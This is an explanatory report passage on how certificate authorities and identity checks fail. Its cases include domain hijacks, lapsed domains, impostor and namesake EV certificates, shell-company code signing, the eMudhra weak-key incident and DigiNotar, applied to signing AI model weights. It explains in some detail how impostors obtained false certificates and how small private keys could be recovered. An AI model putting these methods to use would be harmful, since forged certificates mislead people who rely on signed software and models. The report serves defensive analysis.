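Shortening the time for which a certificate authority can reuse a completed check has a similar effect. Let's Encrypt plans to cut this period from 30 days to seven hours by 2028. The 398-day limit for email certificates would let a hijacker who passed the check once get new certificates for more than a year without passing it again.

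Few domain owners use CAA records, and some use them badly. In data Cimaszewski and colleagues collected in early 2024, only 13.3% of domains had one. The Tor Project, which makes privacy software, allowed Let's Encrypt to issue certificates only to the project's own account, but it also allowed DigiCert and GlobalSign to issue them without any such condition. An attacker could therefore apply to either of those two instead.

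#### Signed DNS

With DNSSEC, a domain's owner signs its records, and the registry publishes a fingerprint of the owner's public key. Software that looks up the domain can use the fingerprint to check that the records were signed with the owner's key. An attacker who redirects the domain to his own servers but leaves the fingerprint in place cannot produce records with valid signatures.

On 17 April 2026, an attacker changed the settings that determine which servers answer for the domain of eth.limo, a gateway to about two million cryptocurrency domain names. Systems that check DNSSEC had stored the fingerprint of the domain's genuine signing key, so they rejected the attacker's records and returned an error, while other systems accepted them. eth.limo concluded that no CA could have issued a valid certificate during the attack. In *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly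 Mitigating an Attack*, Birge-Lee (2026) gives much of the credit to a rule that took effect in March 2026 and requires CAs to check DNSSEC signatures when they validate a domain.

Birge-Lee wrote the first draft of that rule, so he is not neutral, and he concedes that nobody can be completely certain of its effect. But he and his co-authors had earlier evidence for it. Before the rule, Cimaszewski and colleagues tested six large CAs and found that DigiCert and GoDaddy did not check the signatures on CAA records, and that Sectigo began to do so only during the tests. These gaps matter because an attacker who can choose among dozens of CAs needs only one that does not check.

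A registry takeover is much harder for DNSSEC to withstand, because the registry publishes the fingerprint. An attacker who controls the registry can substitute a fingerprint of their own key, or remove the fingerprint so that the domain appears never to have used DNSSEC. Copies of the genuine fingerprint stored by other systems would delay the attacker only until those copies expire. Cimaszewski and colleagues state that their own stronger design is not meant to stop attacks that use a compromised parent domain or stolen credentials for a DNS provider.

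CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99% of measured users in Ghana rely on systems that check DNSSEC signatures, but the .gh registry was still unsigned in late October 2026. Owners of .gh domains therefore had no registry signature to anchor their own.

Elsewhere, most owners have chosen not to sign their domains with DNSSEC. Cimaszewski and colleagues found it on only 5.88% of domains, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of replacing keys and the fear of going offline. That fear is reasonable, since a DNSSEC failure at the German registry on 5 May 2026 caused errors for every .de domain.

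#### Log monitoring

The public logs were the most useful defence in September, although they could only reveal certificates after the attackers had them. The Hacker News found that all the other certificates for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as since at least 10 September had come from Google's own CA, so a Let's Encrypt certificate would have stood out to anyone watching those names. Google later used the logs to find other victims and blocked the certificates issued for their names in Chrome too.

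The response was still slower than the attack. The CAs took between about 34 hours and more than six and a half days to revoke each of the 12 certificates after it entered the logs. By the time they revoked the two .gh certificates on 26 September, the attackers had already used the .sl registry, and a day later they moved on to .as. Chrome's blocking did not reliably protect users of other browsers.

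Google now advises owners to watch the logs for all their domains, including regional ones and ones they do not use. Calder Ridge might well own calderridge.gh and forget it exists. This advice has little value for email certificates, because the logs cover website certificates. If the September attackers also obtained certificates for email addresses, the victims could not have found them in the logs.

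### Domains that lapse

An address can also change hands without any attack. If Calder Ridge merges with another lab, adopts the other lab's name and stops paying for calderridge.example, the registration will eventually expire and anyone can register the domain. The new owner can set up releases@calderridge.example, answer the CA's email and receive a certificate for an address that appears in years of the lab's correspondence. Again the CA has made no mistake, since the new owner does control the address.

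For a time, two parties could hold valid certificates for the same address. Calder Ridge's old certificate works until it expires or the CA revokes it, and the CA may not learn that the domain has a new owner. A former employee who still has the private key could keep signing as releases@calderridge.example, while the stranger who now owns the domain does the same with a new key.

*The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014) examined internet resources that could be taken over through expired domain names. Over more than 30 months, the researchers combined several sources of data, including the European registry of network address blocks. In that registry alone, they found 214 expired names that gave control of 773 blocks of 256 addresses each (nearly 200,000 addresses in all) and of 54 larger networks. Someone who registered one of these names could have posed as the rightful holder of the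 resources and taken them over. About 90% of the resources were still in use.

The figures are old and count networks rather than email certificates. But they show that organisations with technical staff lose track of domains they still depend on, and that an expired name can still count as proof of authority in other people's records long after its owner has gone. The problem persists, and Ristić points to recent research on "zombie" domains, which other systems still use after they expire and which are a particular risk for AI projects that rely on outside repositories.

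The technical defences can't help much, because they all protect the domain's current owner. Checks from Frankfurt, Tokyo and Chicago will all show that the stranger controls the domain. The old CAA record disappears with the old registration, and the stranger can publish another. If he uses DNSSEC, the registry will publish the fingerprint of his key. The logs may show that someone has obtained a new website certificate, but Calder Ridge no longer has any right to object. Renewing a domain usually costs very little, so Calder Ridge would do better to keep renewing it for as long as anybody might trust mail from it.

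### Continuity

Class 1 certificates are still best at the use VeriSign saw for them in 1997, recognising the same sender from one message to the next. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the key stays the same. If the same private key signed both messages, they came from the same holder, unless someone has stolen the key. If the second message has a new key and a new certificate for the same address, the engineer knows only that each signer passed a check on that address at some point.

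A record of past keys would expose many of the deceptions that an address check misses. Someone who hijacks calderridge.example, or a stranger who registers the domain after it lapses, can obtain a new certificate for it but does not have Calder Ridge's private key, so the engineer's program could detect that the key had changed. For a lookalike address, the record would contain no earlier keys.

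Browser makers once tried something similar for websites, called key pinning. On a first visit, the browser recorded the keys the site listed, and it later rejected any others, even with a valid certificate. Cimaszewski and colleagues explain that browser makers gave it up because people were unprotected on their first visit, and because a site owner who configured it wrongly or changed keys carelessly could lock visitors out.

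An email program could avoid the lockouts by warning the recipient of a new key instead of rejecting the message. Honest senders also change keys, so the engineer would need a way to tell an ordinary change from a hijack. Calder Ridge could announce its new key in a message signed with the old one. If it had lost the old key, the engineer could call the lab at a number she already had.

Organisations seem able to keep a credential long enough to make this practical. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that, among domains whose owners requested a second certificate at least 60 days after the first, 93.6% used the same account at the CA. A key pair identifies each account. The comparison is loose because these keys are for dealing with a CA, not for signing mail.

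Continuity helps a hospital most if it has dealt with Calder Ridge for years, and does not help at all with a first message. If an impostor sent that message, the same key on the next ten shows only that the impostor sent those too. Continuity can still help a developer who has no company and prefers not to give a name. The developer can release models from one address, sign each release with the same key, and build a reputation that other people cannot easily claim.

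## How checks on an organisation's identity fail

People have obtained certificates naming organisations they had no right to name, and others have obtained accurate certificates that could still mislead their readers. A certificate that names a company ought to be harder to misuse than one that shows only an address, because an impostor who wants to sign as Calder Ridge AI Ltd has to get past a CA that looks the company up in a register and contacts it. The best-documented failures involve website certificates and code signing, in which a developer signs a program so that users can check where it came from. The identity checks for these certificates resemble those for email certificates and are sometimes stricter. A signed program is also the closest thing in common use to a signed file of model weights.

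### Facts that an impostor can copy or plant

VeriSign's original class 2 check, offered in 1997, compared an applicant's personal details with credit files. Ellison and Schneier (2000) argued in *Ten Risks of PKI* that a match proves only that the applicant knows the data. (PKI, or public key infrastructure, means keys, certificates and the CAs behind them.) People can prove who they are at a distance by revealing a secret they share with the person checking. A credit bureau shares no secret with the people in its files, because it sells the contents to others. So an applicant who gives the right date of birth and former address may be the person in the file or a thief who has bought a copy. Companies are even more exposed, because the law requires their details to be in a public register.

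An impostor may also be able to write the record that the CA consults. In spring 2018 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, tested Dun & Bradstreet, a business-data firm whose records, he said, supported most American requests for extended validation (EV), the strictest grade of website certificate. He described the test that September on a Mozilla mailing list, in an exchange with Zacharopoulos (2018).

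Carroll asked Dun & Bradstreet to change the listed address of a company he owned in Kentucky to a nonexistent one in Toledo, Ohio. The firm accepted the change a couple of days later. He had also registered a second Kentucky company as "Cloudflare, Inc", the name of a large internet infrastructure company in San Francisco. He then gave it an address one street number away from the real Cloudflare's, and Dun & Bradstreet accepted that too. The second company's record now showed a convincing address and Carroll's telephone number.

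Carroll used it to order an EV certificate from the CA Comodo. Someone at Comodo found the real Cloudflare in another database and asked him about the "similar" company, but dropped the matter when he gave a valid Dun & Bradstreet number. He also passed the call-back, and so had passed the two checks that a relying party would have counted on. Comodo then cancelled the order just before issuing the certificate and would not tell him why. Dun & Bradstreet banned his account shortly afterwards, so he concluded that Comodo had reported him.

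Zacharopoulos replied that the rules already covered the problem. A CA may not rely on information that it knows to be self-reported and unverified. It should judge a database one field at a time, since the same record might contain a registration number taken from a government register and a telephone number that nobody checked. He believed that several government registers accept whatever address a company gives, because they have no reason to expect a lie and can sometimes prosecute a company that tells one.

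Reliable contact details matter most for the call-back. For email certificates, the CA/Browser Forum lets a CA confirm these details with the same kinds of source that it used for the company's name. If the name and contact details come from a single record that an impostor has edited, the call-back will repeat the first check's mistake.

### An impostor who claims to work for the company

On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign issued two code-signing certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who had falsely claimed to be a Microsoft employee. According to Microsoft's March security bulletin (2001), they were class 3 certificates, VeriSign's strictest kind.

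VeriSign was wrong about the applicant's authority to act for Microsoft, not about the company's existence or name. VeriSign's 1997 practice statement provided for a call to a number from an independent source, but it is unclear whether anyone made such a call in this case. *Microsoft says beware of stolen certificates* (Lemos, 2001) quotes a VeriSign vice president, Mahi de Silva, who blamed "human error" and declined to explain how the company verified requests.

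A later check caught the fraud. After issuing a certificate, VeriSign emailed the customer to confirm the order. eWeek's *False ID* (2001) reports that Microsoft replied in March that it had never ordered the certificates. By then the impostor had had them for about six weeks. De Silva was somewhat reassured that this "second-stage" screening had worked, but VeriSign would have had nothing to revoke if it had waited for Microsoft's reply before issuing the certificates. The letter that VeriSign used to post to class 2 customers also came too late, because it was sent after the certificate had been issued.

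#### Why revocation did not work

VeriSign revoked both certificates and put them on its revocation list, but this did little good at first. A certificate should include the address where software can download the issuer's list. VeriSign's code-signing certificates lacked this address, so Windows could not find the list. eWeek instead blamed Microsoft for temporarily disabling the automatic use of such lists in its browser, Internet Explorer.

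Both explanations are probably right, judging by Microsoft's update, which placed a copy of the list on the user's computer, added a program to consult it, and switched on revocation checking in Internet Explorer for software publishers' certificates. Microsoft's *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates* states that the update was ready less than a week after the company warned its customers. Microsoft produced it for every version of Windows since 1995, and some users had to reinstall it whenever they upgraded. Only the impostor had the private keys, so Microsoft could not test the update on a forged program. Instead, it revoked one of its own certificates and tested with that.

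Windows offered one protection that did not depend on revocation. It recorded a user's trust in each certificate separately, so someone who had told it always to trust Microsoft's software would still have seen a warning the first time a program arrived with one of the false certificates. But the warning would have named Microsoft as the signer, and Microsoft conceded that even a security-conscious user might have agreed to run the program. A careful user could have checked the certificate's date, since Microsoft had obtained no genuine certificates on the two days the false ones were issued, but hardly anyone would have known to do this before the bulletin came out.

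Nobody reported any damage, and VeriSign said that these were the only false certificates it knew of among more than 500,000. This is weak evidence that there were no others, because VeriSign learned of these two only when the real company answered an email, which a smaller firm might have taken for spam. Class 3 certificates came with up to $100,000 of liability protection, but Lemos notes that it was for the customer, which here meant Microsoft. Ellison and Schneier had complained the year before that every practice statement they had read disclaimed all liability.

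A modern certificate obtained in the same way would be very hard for the hospital engineer to detect, because it would name Calder Ridge AI Ltd and contain the company's real registration number. If she looked the number up, she would find the right company and directors, which would make her more confident in the forgery.

### Two companies with one name

In 2017 Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, although a well-known payments company of the same name already existed in Delaware. *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that this was lawful because every American state runs its own company register, and a company in Delaware has no exclusive right to its name elsewhere. Comodo then issued Carroll an EV certificate for "Stripe, Inc".

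According to his account, quoted in *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018), he paid $100 to set up the company and $77 for the certificate, and spent less than an hour of his own time. The certificate was issued about 48 hours after the company was incorporated.

Carroll had told Comodo the truth, and everything in the certificate was accurate. The company existed and he represented it. But a visitor to his website could easily have mistaken it for the payments company's, particularly in Apple's browser, Safari. Willison (2017), in *12th December 2017*, points out that Safari then showed the verified company name in place of the web address. A criminal would therefore not have needed a lookalike domain. Another researcher went further and obtained an EV certificate for a company that he had named "Identity Verified", a case that Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) also mention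 in *The Web's Identity Crisis*.

Defenders of EV answered that a criminal who registered a company would leave a paper trail. Carroll replied that Dun & Bradstreet had asked him only a few simple questions, and that neither Kentucky nor the agent who handled his registration had tried to verify his identity. In his view, a criminal could cheaply buy a stolen identity together with the answers to such questions. If he was right, the paper trail would lead to the person whose identity was stolen.

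#### Whether an accurate certificate can be misleading

Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018. In April another CA, GoDaddy, issued one to the same company and then revoked it too. *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky* (Hardeman, 2018) started a long argument on Mozilla's mailing list about whether either CA should have revoked the company's certificate.

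The rules for website certificates required a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of finding that any information in it was "inaccurate or misleading". Wayne Thayer of Mozilla thought this rule clearly applied to Carroll's certificate. Hardeman agreed that the name was misleading, because most people who recognise it will think of the payments company. Ryan Sleevi disagreed, because the full certificate correctly identified a legitimate organisation. He suggested that if browsers showed only part of the certificate, the fault might lie with the browsers. Eric Mill asked what made the payments company more deserving of the name than Carroll's company.

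Mill's question is the hardest for anyone who wants CAs to police names. A CA that protects the better-known of two organisations with the same name has to decide which one that is, and a small business could lose its certificate because a larger one later wanted the same name. Sleevi noted that the domain name system has a formal procedure for such disputes, with some safeguards for both sides, while CAs had nothing similar.

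Comodo later reversed its position, saying that an employee had revoked the certificate in error (*On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, 2018, published by Sectigo, as Comodo's certificate business was later renamed). Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone, and his website contained an essay about the problem. Comodo apologised, offered him a new certificate and said it would train its staff to treat deceptive, criminal or harmful use of a shared name as grounds for revocation. This policy is fairer to honest businesses that share a name, but it means that the CA acts only after someone has misused the certificate.

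DigiCert (2018) described how a CA could step in before issuing a certificate. It compared each EV order with the EV certificates it had already issued. If another customer had one in the same name, it held the order and asked that customer whether the request was authorised. DigiCert admitted that its procedure for disputes was not well defined. The method also favours whoever got a certificate first, and it probably would not help a famous company that had bought its certificate from a different CA. Hardeman suggested that CAs should publish EV applications before issuing the certificates, so that anyone could object.

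Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules for email certificates, a CA may check for namesakes or trademarks but does not have to. The rules have headings for the uniqueness of names and for the recognition and role of trademarks, but the entry under each is "No stipulation". Someone could therefore register Calder Ridge AI, Inc in Kentucky, buy a domain with a similar name and obtain a valid organisation-validated certificate, as Carroll did for his website. The original Calder Ridge would have no right under these rules to be told.

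### Real companies as fronts

The checks can also correctly identify a company that is only a front for criminals. Criminals once mainly stole signing keys from honest developers, but since about 2017 many have obtained their own certificates.

The minutes of an October meeting of the CA/Browser Forum (2025) describe two main kinds of company behind abused code-signing certificates. Some are shell companies that criminals create to sign malware. CAs make extra checks on very young companies, so the owners often wait until the shell is old enough, for example three years, and then request certificates aggressively. The others are real companies that criminals have hijacked or impersonated. This happens where the company register has weak controls over changes to its records, and where a stranger can claim a dormant company with very little proof.

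Most of the abuse involved one-year certificates, and almost none involved three-year ones. The minutes don't include an explanation, but a criminal who expects the CA to revoke a certificate within weeks has little reason to pay for three years.

Either method would also work against identity checks on AI developers and auditors. Calder Ridge might merge with another lab and leave the old company on the register with no staff and no business. Someone who persuaded the registrar to list them as its new director could then apply for a certificate in the name the hospital remembers. The owners of a sham audit firm could instead register Penhallow Assurance LLP, leave it alone for three years and then apply. A minimum age rule would delay them but would not show what the firm was for.

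#### Fox Tempest

In May 2026 Microsoft disrupted a criminal group that it calls Fox Tempest, which sold code signatures to other criminals. Customers uploaded their malware to a website, and the group signed it with certificates from Artifact Signing, a Microsoft service that issues short-lived code-signing certificates to developers. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) attributes to the group more than 1,000 certificates and hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Azure, the company's cloud service. Its count is probably accurate, since Microsoft ran the service that issued the certificates.

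Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group invented identities and impersonated legitimate organisations to open the accounts, and that its proceeds were in the millions. The Hacker News quotes Microsoft as saying the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada, and reports that the service cost $5,000 to $9,000. Customers could disguise their malware as Microsoft Teams or other familiar programs.

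The case suggests that short-lived certificates are a weak defence against this kind of fraud. They limit what a thief can do with one stolen key, but a group that can pass the identity check whenever it likes can order another certificate.

#### A telecoms company and a chiropractor

Stricter checks have not kept criminals out either. In autumn 2026, the security blog Rogue Authority published two analyses of malware signed with EV certificates. The AI model Claude produced both, working as an agent on the samples.

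Rogue Authority's *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026) describes a program that opened a working document viewer while a hidden module waited for commands from the attacker's server. Its certificate named a telecommunications company in Guangzhou, China. The program used three other names, one for its publisher, one in the file's details and one on the screen, none of them connected with that company. The CA, Sectigo, revoked the certificate and backdated the revocation to the day of issue, which invalidated every signature made under it. The blog's team has reported more than 2,500 samples of signed malware and counts a signer with no link to the product among the most common patterns.

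Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) describes a fake advertising contract that installed malware and searched the victim's computer for cryptocurrency wallets. One of its files was signed with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice, which may well have known nothing about it. A small firm outside the software business is a convenient front because it is genuinely registered and has no reason to watch for code-signing certificates in its name.

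There are many more such certificates than individual cases show. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, examines 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows programs and identifies 43,286 abused certificates. It sorts them into five types of abuse, so failed identity checks may not explain every case. The figures show that valid signatures are no longer rare on malware, but they don't show what share of all code-signing certificates criminals obtain, because the study started from programs already known to be malicious.

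### How much attention readers pay to verified names

Even an accurate, honestly issued certificate protects the hospital engineer only if she or her software uses the name in it. For about a decade, browsers gave people a chance to do so by showing the company's legal name beside the address, often in green, when a website had an EV certificate.

Thompson and colleagues at Google tested whether showing the organisation's name made any difference to Chrome users. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the name from a randomly chosen 1% of people with the standard version of the browser, who saw only the ordinary padlock. Another 1% still saw the name. Each group contained millions of installations. The experiment imitated an attack in which a criminal copies a website exactly but cannot get an EV certificate in the victim's name. If people relied on the name, those who could no longer see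 it should have become more cautious.

| What people did on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, as a share of page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted the browser's offer to fill in card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download, as a share of page visits | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Left the page by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Opened the panel with information about the site | 0.25% | 0.02% |

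Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People who could see the name clicked on it more, but they hardly ever did anything in the panel that opened. Some may have clicked by accident, since the name took up a lot of space. Thompson and colleagues also analysed the 20 most-visited sites with EV certificates separately. On one of them, people who could not see the name made about four fewer visits each, from an average of nearly 19, and this difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers could not adjust it for how much each person used the web.

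They then tested the "Stripe, Inc" trick. They showed 592 Americans a picture of PayPal's login page and 650 Britons a picture of HSBC bank's login page. The company name beside the address was correct, but some participants saw the country code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil next to it. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of Americans and 5% of Britons in any group mentioned the code, and some of those were not worried. One participant had never noticed "MX" on a PayPal page before but thought it seemed legitimate.

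Web addresses were no better at showing people whose site they were on. When 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page with a tinyurl.com address, 85% identified the site as Google and 13% gave the right answer.

The main experiment could not detect every reaction, such as the use of a throwaway password. It also did not test a fake site with an obviously wrong address, where a missing name might have prompted a second look. Chrome's data did not include anything about who the users were, so specialists could have behaved differently from everyone else. An engineer who is about to install a model in a hospital has more reason to be careful than an online shopper, but she is still unlikely to open a certificate unless something makes her suspicious, which a convincing forgery would not do.

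Legal names may also mean little to the people who read them. The personal finance site Mint had a certificate in the name of its owner, Intuit Inc. Many people know an AI model by its product name but don't know which company is legally responsible for it, so they might not notice if a certificate named the wrong one.

There is little evidence that a better display would have helped. Thompson and colleagues cite a laboratory test by Sobey and others in which half of the 28 participants noticed a more prominent design and only a few seemed to use it in their decisions.

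Browser makers began hiding the company name verified by Extended Validation (EV) certificates. Safari stopped showing it in 2018. Hunt's *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead* mocked Comodo for still selling EV certificates with the promise of a green address bar. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the name into a panel that users have to open. The certificate authorities' checks were no weaker than before, but most visitors no longer saw the result.

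### Numbers, telephone calls and software

Defenders of identity certificates can point to several remedies, each of which answers a different failure.

A registration number or an LEI distinguishes companies with the same name. Calder Ridge AI Ltd and its Kentucky namesake can't share a number in the British register, so the hospital could compare the number in the certificate with the one in its contract with the lab. The number doesn't protect against an impostor like the one who deceived VeriSign, because his certificate would contain the real company's number.

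A call-back guards against impostors who copy facts about an organisation or falsely claim to act for it. Someone who has only read Calder Ridge's entry in the register cannot answer the company's telephone. Today's email rules require this contact before the first certificate is issued, whereas in 2001 Microsoft's answer came six weeks too late. Carroll's test with "Cloudflare, Inc" shows that a call-back works only if the impostor has not supplied the telephone number. It does not help with namesakes, because if a CA rings the Kentucky company, its owner will truthfully confirm that he ordered the certificate.

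Neither remedy exposes a shell company, because its owner has a genuine number and answers the telephone himself. CAs have had more success after a certificate has been abused. According to the Forum's minutes, when someone reports one such certificate, the CA can often find others through shared contact details and account data, and may revoke several at once. To recognise a sham auditor before it does harm, somebody would have to examine its work and staff, which none of the checks in the email rules involves.

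Software can make up for readers' inattention. The hospital's program could refuse any model whose certificate lacked the number it had stored for Calder Ridge. Thompson and colleagues recommend something similar for websites. They found that signs people have to notice for themselves were of little use, and would prefer browsers to interrupt with a warning when an address looks suspiciously like a popular one. The same comparison would also catch some fronts. A program set to accept only Calder Ridge's signature would reject a chiropractor's, even if the chiropractor's certificate was genuine.

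However, the program must be told which company to check for. This is easy when the hospital has a contract and much harder when the engineer has just found a model through a search. A software maker could supply a list of known AI developers with their registration numbers, and warn her whenever a certificate contains a listed name with the wrong number. Such a list is practical because so few companies develop frontier models. But whoever kept it would have to answer the question Mill put to the CAs in 2018, and explain to a small company with an honest claim to its name why the warning appears on its models and not on its rival's.

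## How certificate authorities fail and who supervises them

In most of the failures so far, an impostor deceived a CA, or told it the truth and let the certificate mislead other people. Someone who has a CA's signing key doesn't need to deal with the CA. He can write "Calder Ridge AI Ltd" and the company's registration number into a certificate, sign it with the key, and send it to the hospital engineer with a doctored model. Her program will accept the certificate even if Calder Ridge has never been a customer of that CA.

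### One bad CA is enough

Nearly every CA in a root store is allowed to certify any name. Calder Ridge can buy its certificate from the most careful CA in the store, but the engineer's program would accept a certificate in the lab's name from almost any other.

Suppose that a root store contains n CAs, that each has the same chance p of a serious failure in a given year, and that the failures are independent of one another. The chance that every CA gets through the year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is:

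1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 hypothetical CAs independently has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 9.5%. Over a decade, that chance rises to about 63%, even though each CA would fail only once in a thousand years on average.

If Calder Ridge's own CA were perfect, the other 99 would still leave a yearly risk of 9.4%. If one CA on the list had a 5% chance of failure instead of 0.1%, the total would rise to about 14%. Cutting the list to ten reliable CAs would lower the total to 1%.

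In practice, failures are correlated because CAs buy similar hardware, run similar software and hire auditors from the same small group of firms. For a given p, these shared causes make at least one failure in a year less likely than the formula suggests, but make it more likely that several CAs will fail together. That could be worse, since software makers can drop one CA without much disruption but not twenty.

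A CAA record can't protect Calder Ridge either, because a forger with a CA's key can ignore the record and the engineer's program doesn't check it.

### The eMudhra keys

On 17 October 2026, a researcher who goes by the name Wayne told Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Indian CA eMudhra that he had the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediate CAs. He had signed a short message with each key as proof, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident.

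*Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains how anyone could have worked out the private keys without stealing them. Each private key is a whole number, d, and its public key is d × G. G is a fixed point on a mathematical curve, the same for everyone, and d × G means adding together d copies of G by the curve's rules. Computing the public key from d is quick, but recovering d from the public key is infeasible if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10^115 possibilities.

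All eight of eMudhra's private keys were numbers below 256. An attacker could compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until a result matched the public key in the certificate, which would take at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight keys on his laptop in less than a second.

| What the intermediate CAs could issue | Their private keys |
|---|---|
| Domain-validated website certificates | 156 and 230 |
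| Organisation-validated website certificates | 155 and 4 |
| Extended-validation website certificates | 115 and 56 |
| Code-signing certificates | 66 and 237 |

An honest CA checks an applicant's identity before signing a certificate. A forger who can produce the CA's signature can skip those checks and put any company's name in the certificate. Extended validation (EV) certificates, the strictest grade, were therefore no harder to forge than domain validation (DV) certificates, the loosest. A search that counts up from 1 even reaches both EV keys before either DV key.

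VeriSign's 1997 rules called for stronger protection of the signing keys behind classes 2 and 3 than of those behind class 1, so a failure in class 1 might not have affected the higher classes. eMudhra created the keys for all its grades on the same day. If a single issuer ran every tier of a scheme for AI organisations, a failure on a single day could likewise make an "approved auditor" certificate as easy to forge as a certificate for an email address.

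#### How it happened

A CA creates its most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted session that should leave the private keys inside a hardware security module, a device built to stop anyone from copying them out. eMudhra held the ceremony on 30 April 2025. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company's first explanation was that a mistake had produced a second, weak set of keys, which it had published instead of the intended ones.

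*The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises the fuller account that followed on 10 November. All 16 keys from the ceremony had passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer, outside the security module. The other eight were of a different type and were not weak. But eMudhra could not show that it had handled them as its published practices required, and it had revoked their certificates three days earlier.

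eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as the reason. Someone asked on Mozilla's public ticket why it had not given "key compromise" instead, and eMudhra had not replied by 14 November.

Another CA, Sectigo, increased the damage in May 2025 by cross-signing all eight weak keys, which means that it issued a second certificate for each one under its own root. CAs do this so that software without the newer company's root will still accept its certificates. A program that had dropped eMudhra's root could therefore still have trusted a forgery through Sectigo's. Helme notes that the certificates passed every structural check and that the fault could be found only by trying small numbers.

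#### Who was exposed

Anyone who looked at the certificates during those 17 months could have recovered the keys. eMudhra knows of no misuse, and India's computer emergency response team had seen none by 21 October. This is weak evidence that the keys weren't misused, because a forger would have had no reason to contact eMudhra or leave any trace there.

Browsers were probably safe throughout. The major ones accept a website certificate only with proof that it was submitted to public logs, and the logs contain no certificates from these eight CAs. Most other software does not require such proof. Helme lists curl, Python, Node, Go, Java and git among the programs that, by default, trust a stored list of CAs and check neither the logs nor whether a certificate has been revoked.

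This matters for AI models because engineers often download weights with a script instead of a browser. An attacker who controlled part of the network between the hospital and Calder Ridge's server could have used the number 156 to forge a certificate for the lab's download site. He could then have sent the engineer's Python script a different file, and the script would have reported a secure connection.

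Protection reached different programs at very different speeds.

| Software | When it blocked the weak keys |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October |
| Firefox | 17 October, less than three hours after Mozilla received the report |
| Safari, Mail and other apps that use Apple's security software | 19 October |
| Microsoft's platforms | 20 October |
| Python's certifi list of CAs | 19 October, for users who install the new version |
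| Command-line tools built into macOS | 9 November, for users who update |

Browser makers could act within hours because they send their own lists of blocked certificates to every copy of the browser. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), Chrome's entry blocked the keys themselves, so it also covered the certificates from Sectigo, and users did not have to update or restart anything.

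Elsewhere the clean-up will take years. In *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, Greig (2026) quotes Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype, who expects the problem to persist in old releases, forgotten servers and devices with their own lists of CAs. The weak intermediate certificates were not due to expire until April 2040.

Attackers may already have tried to exploit this. Antipov (2026), in *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам*, reports that Cloudflare saw suspicious connections even after eMudhra revoked the certificates. Some of these connections could have been harmless, since the website about the incident offers test pages with forged certificates so people can check their own software.

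### DigiNotar

Before eMudhra, the standard example of a failed CA was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In summer 2011 an intruder broke into its network and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered all of google.com. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

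DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public or the browser makers. The fraud came to light at the end of August, when an Iranian Gmail user asked on a help forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used, so it rejected the false certificate, which other browsers accepted.

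DigiNotar had passed its audits, and PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified it under the European standard for CAs. Its server rooms were well protected, but the intruder came in over the network. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the break-in, found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them. The servers it examined had no antivirus software, and the public web servers ran outdated programs.

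DigiNotar's records were too damaged to show every certificate the intruder had issued, so nobody could block the false ones one by one. Browser makers instead removed the company's root certificates. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first continued to trust certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's own root, but it stopped a few days later. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the fraud becoming public.

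eMudhra's case had no intruder, and its keys were open to everyone, not to a single thief. It also reacted much faster, revoking the eight certificates within 14 hours by its chairman's account. But the two companies had one thing in common. eMudhra said that its weak keys had survived two independent audits.

### When a signature algorithm fails

A CA's signature can be forged even when its key is safe, if the mathematics behind the signature is weak. The assumption that CAs fail independently then no longer holds, because every CA that uses the same algorithm fails together, at every grade. In 2008, researchers exploited a flaw in MD5, an old method of making fingerprints, to turn an ordinary website certificate into a working CA certificate. Some CAs were still using MD5, although CAs had known for years that it was weak.

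RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the kinds in common use, could fail in a similar way, because a large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys from the public ones. In August 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published its first standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

Replacing the older algorithms everywhere is slow, because CAs need new roots and every program that keeps its own list of trusted roots has to add them. If somebody broke an old algorithm, signatures already made with it could no longer be trusted either. A website needs a good signature only while somebody is visiting, but a hospital may want to check the signature on a model's safety report years after Penhallow wrote it. By then, a forger who could break the old algorithm might be able to sign a false report and backdate it.

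### What auditors look at

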